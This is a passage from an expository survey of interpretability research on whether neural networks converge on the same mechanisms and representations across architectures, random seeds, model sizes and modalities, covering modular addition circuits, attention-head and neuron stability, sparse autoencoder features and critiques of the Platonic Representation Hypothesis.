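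The agreement between the three architectures is less surprising given how two of them are built. If a network adds the embeddings first, its hidden units receive only the sum and have to treat a and b alike, so the phases for a and b are equal by design. Uniform attention also strongly favours equal phases. The transformer with learned attention was more informative because it had more freedom to treat the two inputs differently, yet it still treated them mostly alike.

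Some of the paper's other results support the older distinction. The two kinds of transformer still differ considerably on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how similarly the two inputs affect the scores. The gap between them was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of architectures, although the measure can't always classify an individual network. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer units also contain the product terms that a clock needs. The paper describes attention here as a weak source of non-linearity. This suggests that these networks are mostly pizzas with some clock-like units, and that the clock was not simply a mistake.

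### What varies, and what decides it

Even when networks share the abstract algorithm, whether they learn a disc or a torus depends on the architecture, and which frequencies they use depends on the run. The task doesn't require a disc. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the phases for a and b are independent, a network with suitable output weights still gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network's width increases.

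Which frequency each unit learns may follow a rule. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained with n = 23. Each unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. These grow at different rates, and eventually one dominates. That frequency tends to be the one that starts out largest and whose phases in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights start out closest to the relationship they will have after training. He and colleagues proved this for a simplified network with small starting weights.

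The generalisation that each unit settles on the frequency with the best start could be lawlike, because it implies what would have happened with different starting weights. If every network trained so far had used frequency 17, by contrast, that would be an accident. How much networks vary also depends on the level of description. In a layer as wide as the one in He and colleagues' network, some unit settles on each of the 11 frequencies, so the network as a whole uses them all even though individual units vary.

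Other features of a training run may be predictable only as averages over many runs. Networks often memorise their training examples long before they get new ones right. Researchers call this delayed transition grokking, and some networks never make it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the hardware, or just the order in which it adds numbers, can determine whether a network trained from a particular random seed groks, but has no detectable effect on the proportion of seeds that grok.

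### Discovery or redescription?

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that McCracken and colleagues unified the clock and the pizza just by describing them more vaguely, which is one half of the grain problem. Their definition of an approximate coset allows any unbroken stretch of a unit's circle, and a unit that follows a single wave is always active on such a stretch. Similarly, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b is always a combination of the four numbers that define the torus. So both results are guaranteed once you know that the units follow waves.

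But the units might not have followed waves, and the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to n. The theory also suggests networks should prefer exact cosets where they exist, and McCracken and colleagues found this preference at n = 66 in every architecture they tested. These are all discoveries about trained networks. Even so, cosine waves may not be the only good description. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, or from a mixture of square and cosine waves, also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

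He et al. predict that when an idealised network that squares its inputs adds a and b, the wrong answers 2a and 2b should also score above the rest, by about half as much as the right answer. If you add 8 and 6 modulo 23, the highest score should go to 14, with smaller peaks at 16 and 12. The claim that networks combine approximate cosets doesn't by itself predict where these smaller peaks will be.

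Researchers can settle this kind of dispute, as work on the rearrangement task shows. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' set-up but, apart from the simplest case, found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, they found that units respond to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. They also intervened on the networks, and the results fitted their account. For example, replacing each unit's usual activation function with an absolute value further reduced the networks' errors.

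In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each side had identified a real property of the units but neither had explained how the units work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't fit and got similar results, so the interventions were weak evidence for that account.

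Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. A good explanation should make the proof much quicker than running the network on every input. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

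Their explanation also solved Chughtai and colleagues' puzzle about the two systems of four-by-four matrices. A complete circuit for the common system needs at least 25 units, while one for the rarer system needs at least 100. Explaining a pattern that the earlier descriptions left unexplained is a good sign of a discovery. In the test, all 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier papers described, but only about half had the complete structure Wu and colleagues had found.

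For modular addition, an intervention by Zhong and colleagues could serve as a similar test. When they kept only one circle, the pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, but the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. You can't predict this contrast from knowing only that both networks use an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Researchers could take hundreds of networks, use each network's phases to predict where it will fail, and then repeat the intervention. The unified account explains the difference between clock and pizza if these predictions succeed for both kinds of transformer, and leaves out a real difference if they fail.

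Researchers in 2026 have not agreed on whether networks all learn modular addition the same way. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* cites the clock and pizza algorithms as evidence that networks can learn the same task through more than one mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites Zhong and colleagues as showing that several algorithms exist and McCracken and colleagues as having unified them.

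Evidence also comes from large language models, which learn much more than modular addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reviews studies that found these models represent numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, even though language models represent months on a circle with twelve positions.

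## What recurs across random seeds and model sizes

In the modular addition experiments, a new seed could change which frequencies a network used, but the units still followed waves. Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models, where nobody knows in advance what mechanisms to expect. Repeating a run with a new seed is the weakest test of whether a generalisation is lawlike, because the rest of the training recipe stays the same. If a mechanism doesn't reappear even then, it can't be a law that every network trained from that recipe has it. Changing model size is a harder test because it alters the recipe.

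Few researchers run even the weakest test. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training). They add that anyone who averages over seeds has already decided to treat the differences as noise rather than something to explain.

### Mechanisms that form on schedule

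Induction heads have the best record of recurring across models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues, reports that they formed in every transformer it followed that had more than one layer. They appeared during a short phase in which the models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The evidence about how much they contribute to this ability is weaker. The researchers thought the heads were responsible for most of it in small models, but were less sure about large ones, which have room for other circuits that combine several heads. These circuits might form during the same phase and account for some of the ability.

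Trott measured when previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with the information they need, develop during training. He gave the 36 Pythia runs sentences from ten stories and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token. In all four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, the highest average for any head began to climb steeply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training text. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, the climb started slightly earlier, was faster and reached a higher peak.

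This agreement is impressive but approximate. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, followed by step 1,000, so two runs could differ in timing by a factor of almost two and still appear to match. Every Pythia model also processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 always comes at about 2 billion tokens. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether the heads depend on the number of updates or the amount of text. Separating the two would require runs with different numbers of tokens per step.

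Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when the activations on all other connections came from a different input. The tasks included completing the sentence about John and Mary, and continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

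Most of the models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name into the prediction, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before the models learned the John and Mary task or as they did so. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the heads can form, which would also limit how fast the models learn. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also reports that heads that may help with ambiguous words appeared at similar times in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million weights.

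The heads in a circuit could change after it had formed. Some heads did a job at one checkpoint but did it weakly or not at all at a later one, although the model performed the task just as well. Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same while different heads carried it out. So a claim such as "head 6 in layer 8 moves the name" can stop being true within a single training run.

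They compared model sizes and checkpoints but not seeds. They also scored heads only against types that earlier researchers had described, so they would have missed any new mechanism. The same type of head can play different roles in different model families. Copy-suppression heads, which make a model less likely to repeat a word it already expects to repeat, reduce performance on the John and Mary task in the original GPT-2 circuit but improve it in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name.

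### Which attention heads have counterparts

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like the order of units. The layer is not arbitrary, but it varies too. In the smallest Pythia model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott found that their position was even less consistent across model sizes, apart from a slight tendency towards the middle layers.

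*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of attention heads across seeds, and it covers every head in a network, whatever the head does. The researchers trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models with 7 million to 124 million weights. The configurations had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers and differed in number of heads, optimiser, and whether they had any layers besides attention. Each of the 24 smaller configurations was trained 50 times with different seeds and the two 12-layer ones 5 times each, for a total of 1,210 networks.

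They scored the stability of a head in four steps:

1. Give two networks the same prompt and record each head's attention pattern, which is a table of how much every position attends to every other.
2. Compare the head's pattern with that of each head in the same layer of the second network, using cosine similarity, and average the results over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat this with all the other networks of the same configuration and average the best scores.

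A head with a perfect counterpart in every network scores 1. Unrelated heads score above 0 because attention weights are never negative and the first token of a prompt can only attend to itself. A score of 0.70 therefore indicates a larger difference than it would if unrelated heads scored 0. Heads have few ways to differ on a very short prompt, which may help explain why scores fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

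In one model with eight layers, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and then recovered. Other deep models had a similar dip near the middle, and the dip was generally deeper in models with more layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, although heads in the middle layers matched with neighbouring layers more often. So a given kind of head appears at roughly the same depth across runs, though not always in the same layer.

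Part of the dip may come from the method, because the low scores may partly reflect how specialised the middle layers are, and not only how much they change from seed to seed. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers are the least like the other heads in their own layer. A specialised head needs a particular counterpart in another network, while almost any head in a layer of similar heads has a good match there.

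Bali and colleagues tested whether the unstable heads matter by disabling one head at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence, but it does not support ignoring the unstable heads.

Stability also depended on the optimiser. The researchers switched from Adam to AdamW, a version with weight decay, which is a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at every update. Stability rose clearly in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Since the matched configurations differed only in the optimiser, this is an intervention in Woodward's sense. It shows that a setting can affect how similar networks are inside while barely affecting their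 performance.

Weight decay may work by keeping the weights small. Within a network, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, but it ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. (In a two-layer network there are only two points to correlate, so the result has to be 1 or −1.)

Finally, Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream, the vectors to which each layer adds its results, and found it more stable across seeds than the heads that feed into it. This could happen if the heads split the computation differently with each seed but their contributions add up to much the same total. The size of the gap means little, though, because the researchers used a different score for the residual stream. That score measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar vectors in both networks, and it ignores any rotation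 between the two sets of vectors.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found large-scale agreement across seeds, but differences in detail. The researchers measured how sensitive a model's components were to different tokens and plotted the results as a map. Maps from four seeds had the same overall layout, including a fin-shaped region for spacing tokens. But the researchers studied only one seed closely and don't know why the maps differed.

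### Few neurons have counterparts

Individual neurons recur much less than the general layout does. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models with the most highly correlated activations over 100 million tokens, then averaged the four correlations.

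Any two networks that process the same text can be expected to show some correlation, so the researchers randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of the other models, found the best correlations with these mixtures, and subtracted their average. They called a neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in a Pythia model but 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, and a lower one would have raised these shares.

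The universal neurons were also active less often than most neurons, and most had a clear interpretation, such as responding to words that begin with a particular letter, text that follows a comma, or medical writing. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them. This suggests that something in how the models are built and trained makes these neurons more likely to form, since chance matches would vary from seed to seed.

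Gurnee and colleagues measured how often single neurons recur, which is a much narrower question than how often features do. Two networks could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, so the other 99% of what the networks learn isn't necessarily accidental.

### Same recipe, different outcomes

With some training recipes, the runs fall into groups that behave quite differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network might learn to move the verb of the main clause, which turns "The unicorn that can fly does sleep" into "Does the unicorn that can fly sleep?" Or it might learn to move the first suitable verb, which gives "Can the unicorn that fly does sleep?" Both rules fitted all the questions in the training data. They then tested the networks on sentences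 for which the rules give different answers.

They trained 80 networks of each kind. When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the main-clause rule, most of the six-layer networks got 100% of the test questions right, but some got 0% because they had learned the other rule. Even when all of them did, some networks learned the wrong rule. The recipe seems to determine which rules a network can learn and how likely each one is, and the seed determines which one it learns. The matrix systems in Chughtai and colleagues' networks varied in a similar way.

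Variation between random seeds can increase or decrease with model size. Three-layer networks trained on the same sentences formed a single group that scored about 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. The two groups appeared only in the larger networks. A different experiment had the opposite result. The researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. Over 80 repetitions, the versions with half a billion weights split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that didn't. With 1.5 billion weights, every version learned the format.

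In a third experiment, the researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. No one-layer network succeeded, however wide. Above a minimum size, some seeds succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see accuracy jump at one size and conclude that the ability always appears there. A better generalisation would give the probability of success at each size.

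Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for circuits. But networks that answer the same question differently must differ internally, so these results show that a new seed can change more than unimportant details. The split did not appear in the training loss, which measures how well the networks predict their training text. The distribution of losses across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

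Predictions on ordinary text also vary between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of models with different seeds differed during training. The predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. Predictions were also more alike for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words with more content. The study compared only the models' outputs, but if mechanisms follow the same pattern, the ones that handle common words should be the most likely to recur.

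### Variation in the network or in the instrument?

Heads and neurons are parts of the network, so researchers can compare them directly. To find features, they often train sparse autoencoders, and that training also starts from a random seed. If two autoencoders find different features in two language models, the language models may differ, or the autoencoders may represent the same thing differently.

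In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much of the variation comes from the autoencoders. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Each learned about 33,000 features. A feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back, and they counted a feature as shared if both directions matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

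The language model was identical in each comparison, so none of this variation came from it. Anyone who compares two language models in this way therefore needs a baseline. If autoencoders trained on two different models shared 40% of their features, that would be little evidence that the models differ, because two autoencoders trained on one model shared only 42%. McCann avoided the problem by using one autoencoder on both models, although good reconstruction didn't guarantee that the features matched.

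In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Removing unstable features had much less effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

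Bali and colleagues found the opposite for attention heads in deep layers, where the unstable ones mattered more. The two results are compatible, because a feature counts as unstable here if a second autoencoder trained on the same network does not recover it, while a head counts as unstable if a second network lacks it.

As a group, the unstable features covered similar directions in different autoencoders, even though they didn't recur individually. The main directions among the unstable features in one autoencoder accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several real features can lie close to a plane or another small subspace, where many different sets of directions can describe the same activations. Each autoencoder then learns one of these sets. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in groups of units in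 image networks.

To test this explanation, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found for the 20 in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace is therefore enough to make features unstable, though the researchers point out that the test doesn't show this is the cause of every unstable feature in GPT-2.

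Another possible cause is too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched features from the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction quality came close to that of the larger run with much less data, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would not know that most of the features were still unsettled.

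More data probably can't remove all the variation. Ghosh and colleagues proved that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data agree in the long run if training succeeds and there is only one best set of features. If features share a subspace in the way Gerasimov and colleagues propose, there is no single best set. In their experiments, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

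The proportion of features that recur also depends partly on which type of autoencoder the researcher chooses. One older design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

But recurrence across autoencoders depends on the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatically generated descriptions of this model's features could still score well, although the model had learned nothing. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and finding it again with another seed is better evidence.

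### What to expect of the next seed

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call agreement between independently trained models reliable if the models meet a stated criterion with at least a chosen probability. Under this definition, a claim that two networks are "the same" has to specify both the criterion and the probability.

Suppose the unconnected university trains its new network from the recipe for Pythia-160M. The best-supported claim is that the network will form certain mechanisms, including previous-token heads and induction heads. The evidence also suggests that previous-token heads will start to appear at around 2 billion tokens, give or take a factor of about two. A claim about where the mechanisms will be should be no more precise than a range of layers, and nobody could say in advance which numbered head will perform a given function. Many other heads,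 particularly in the middle layers, may have no close counterpart in the new network.

Vaguer claims are bound to hold more often than precise ones, but this doesn't explain why previous-token heads form at similar points in training across seeds. Networks could all form these heads but do so at very different times. A theory of how the heads form would therefore have to explain the shared timing separately.

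For a task like turning statements into questions, the university could predict only the chance of each outcome. It would have to train the network and then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers, because the training loss would look the same either way.

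## Whether representations converge across architectures and kinds of data

Two training runs of the same recipe produce networks with the same layers and number of units, so researchers can look for each attention head's counterpart in the other network. An image model and a language model take different inputs and may have no components in common, but researchers can still ask whether the two models treat the same things as similar. If models from very different recipes increasingly agree on which things are similar, generalisations about what networks represent could apply much more widely than generalisations about attention heads.

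### Comparing networks through shared inputs

If one network represents each input with 768 numbers and another uses 4,096, you can't compare the two lists directly. But you can give both networks the same items and compare how the items relate to one another in each network. If one network takes pictures and the other takes text, each item is a picture with its caption, and each network gets the part it can read. A score for how well the two sets of relations agree is a measure of representational similarity.

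In this invented example, each network represents each of six items by a single number, its position on a line, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Nearest item in image model | Nearest item in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | husky | husky |
| Husky | 3 | 1 | wolf | cat |
| Wolf | 4 | 4 | husky | husky |
| Bus | 20 | 23 | lorry | car |
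| Lorry | 21 | 20 | bus | bus |
| Car | 24 | 24 | lorry | bus |

The image model puts the husky next to the wolf, which looks like it, and the language model puts it next to the cat, which is also a pet.

To calculate the mutual nearest-neighbour score, you list each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks, count how many are on both lists, divide by k, and average over the items. With k = 1, three of the six items have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 0.5. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours in both networks are the other two animals, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items, which here is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

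Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items and takes account of how similar they are. You first subtract the average activations from each item's activations. Then, for each pair of items i and j, you multiply their activations coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Call this number Kᵢⱼ in the first network and Lᵢⱼ in the second. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

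where each sum runs over all i and j. It is 1 if the two tables of numbers are proportional, and it doesn't change if you rotate a network's activations or enlarge them evenly. In the example, CKA is 0.98, because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates the sums and both networks have it. The same two networks therefore score 0.5, 0.98 or 1, depending on the measure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

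Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as pictures and text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and more capable models supposedly recover more of that world.

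The researchers first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on more of the tasks in a standard visual benchmark were more similar to each other. They then gave image models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. More detailed captions also increased the overlap.

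Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work for all of them. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen as they grow, which would keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones. These causes leave open how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from shared ways of building and training networks.

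The paper also proves that, in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption, certain models would learn the same similarities between all items. Real captions leave things out, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to convey in a picture.

The highest overlap between an image model and a language model was only 0.16. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, chance is about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance, but more than four-fifths of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues report that they tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even within one modality. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason, but the evidence for convergence still depended on the choice of measure from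 the start.

### What unrelated networks would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on some similarity measures even if their representations have nothing in common. For two unrelated networks, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. In the comparisons between image and language models, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. By contrast, the overlap expected by chance between two sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' width.

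Depth also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. The number of chances for layers to match by chance rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the best score over all the layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is

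(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. The shuffled data serve as a null model, a description of what you would observe if the two networks were unrelated. Shuffling keeps each network's width, depth and activations and removes only the link between pictures and captions.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched image models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation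 Hypothesis, since two networks with the same distances between items would also have the same neighbours.

The uncalibrated trend may itself be lawlike, but only as a regularity in the similarity measure. If wider networks score higher even with the wrong captions, you can expect a still wider network to do so as well, but you can't infer from this what it has learned. A trend in similarity is evidence of convergence only if it exceeds the trend that a null model would produce.

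### How fine the agreement is

In a small collection, two items may be neighbours only because there is nothing closer, like the wolf and the cat in the example. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. With k = 10, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

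Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the representations of networks trained on the same kind of data can match at this level of detail. The overlap between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew if k was always 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

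They also checked whether the original trend could predict new cases, as a lawlike generalisation should. They tested 55 language models, including recent ones stronger than any in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to DINOv2 stopped rising, and a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than their own average did. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

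The captions may be responsible for some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does persist for newer models when the captions are clean and informative, although similarity across modalities remains well below similarity within one. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a language model's score depends on how sensitive it is to a caption's wording, as well as on how closely its representation of the scene matches the image model's. Two language models could therefore match an image model equally well on scenes and still get different scores.

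### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling captions shows what unrelated networks would score. To find out how much of the similarity comes from training, researchers can compare networks that still have their random starting weights. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) did this with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher before training, at 0.592 against 0.435. The researchers didn't calibrate these scores, so the models' width may have inflated CKA, but width can't explain the neighbour overlap, for which the chance level is below 0.01.

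Some similarity therefore comes from architecture alone, and training made these models less alike. Similarity that exists before training may still follow reliably from the architecture, but it isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.

Usama and Chang go further and describe the similarity that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and shared data. The claim about architecture is doubtful if it means that similarity present before training survived. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that untrained image models from the same architectural family shared 83% of their neighbours on average, and those from different families about 54%. But trained and untrained models had almost no neighbours in common. Training had replaced the original arrangement, so any agreement between trained models must have arisen mostly during training. Architecture can still influence what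 models learn. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports that architectural family was the main predictor of similarity among the trained image models it compared.

Other comparisons with untrained networks give different results. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models were 30 to 100 times more alike than untrained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that 79 untrained image networks shared structure well above chance, but predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex much less accurately than trained networks did. The size of the untrained baseline evidently depends on the models, the inputs and the measure, so researchers can't reuse a baseline from another study.

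### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To supply the missing comparison, a global measure that ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the six-item example, each network's tree has five links, and the two trees share three (cat to husky, husky to wolf, and bus to lorry), so the overlap is 0.6.

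After calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then reduced the weight of each shared link according to how much its length differed between the networks. At the most tolerant setting, a link twice as long in one network as in the other counted for half, and the neighbour score fell to about 86% of its original value. At the next setting, the same link counted for about a thousandth and the score fell to 39%, and at the one after that it fell to 6%. Some loss was guaranteed, because the weights can only lower the score. The rise with model size also flattened, which is stronger evidence that the networks differ on distances. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, but much less on the distances between them.

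In October, Shi and colleagues replied to all of these studies with the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. They treat each measure, together with a pass mark and a way of applying it, as a criterion that a pair of models can pass or fail. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest, exact agreement on all distances, implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies agreement on both neighbours and spanning trees. Neither of these implies the other, so the criteria form a branching structure, called a lattice, rather than a single scale.

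On this account, Huh and colleagues made a claim near the top of the lattice and supported it with evidence from near the bottom. Many later disagreements arise because people use "converge" for different criteria. For example, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection but kept k fixed, which made their criterion finer. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found to the change of scale. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their seed hardly changed. Both groups therefore find that image and language models agree only at a coarse scale.

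The reply to You and colleagues is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-item example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the trees differ in the one long link between the animals and the vehicles. In real pairs of image and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. Nearly every pair shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links increases with model size. Most of the evidence for convergence on a global structure therefore repeats the evidence for local convergence.

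### When calibration removes a trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether calibration had shown that the CKA trend was spurious. The threshold mostly reflects the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that produced the best real score. Suppose a pair of small models has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a pair of larger models has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. The calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so they fall with size although the raw scores rise. Yet the best-matching layers could have a low chance level and a similarity that does increase with size.

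They found this effect in some language model families but not in others. The correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

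This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. There were only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values before scaling each item's activations to the same length. When Shi and colleagues scaled the activations without limiting extreme values, the trend halfway through the BLOOMZ models went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So a routine data-processing choice can reverse even the neighbour trend, which survived calibration.

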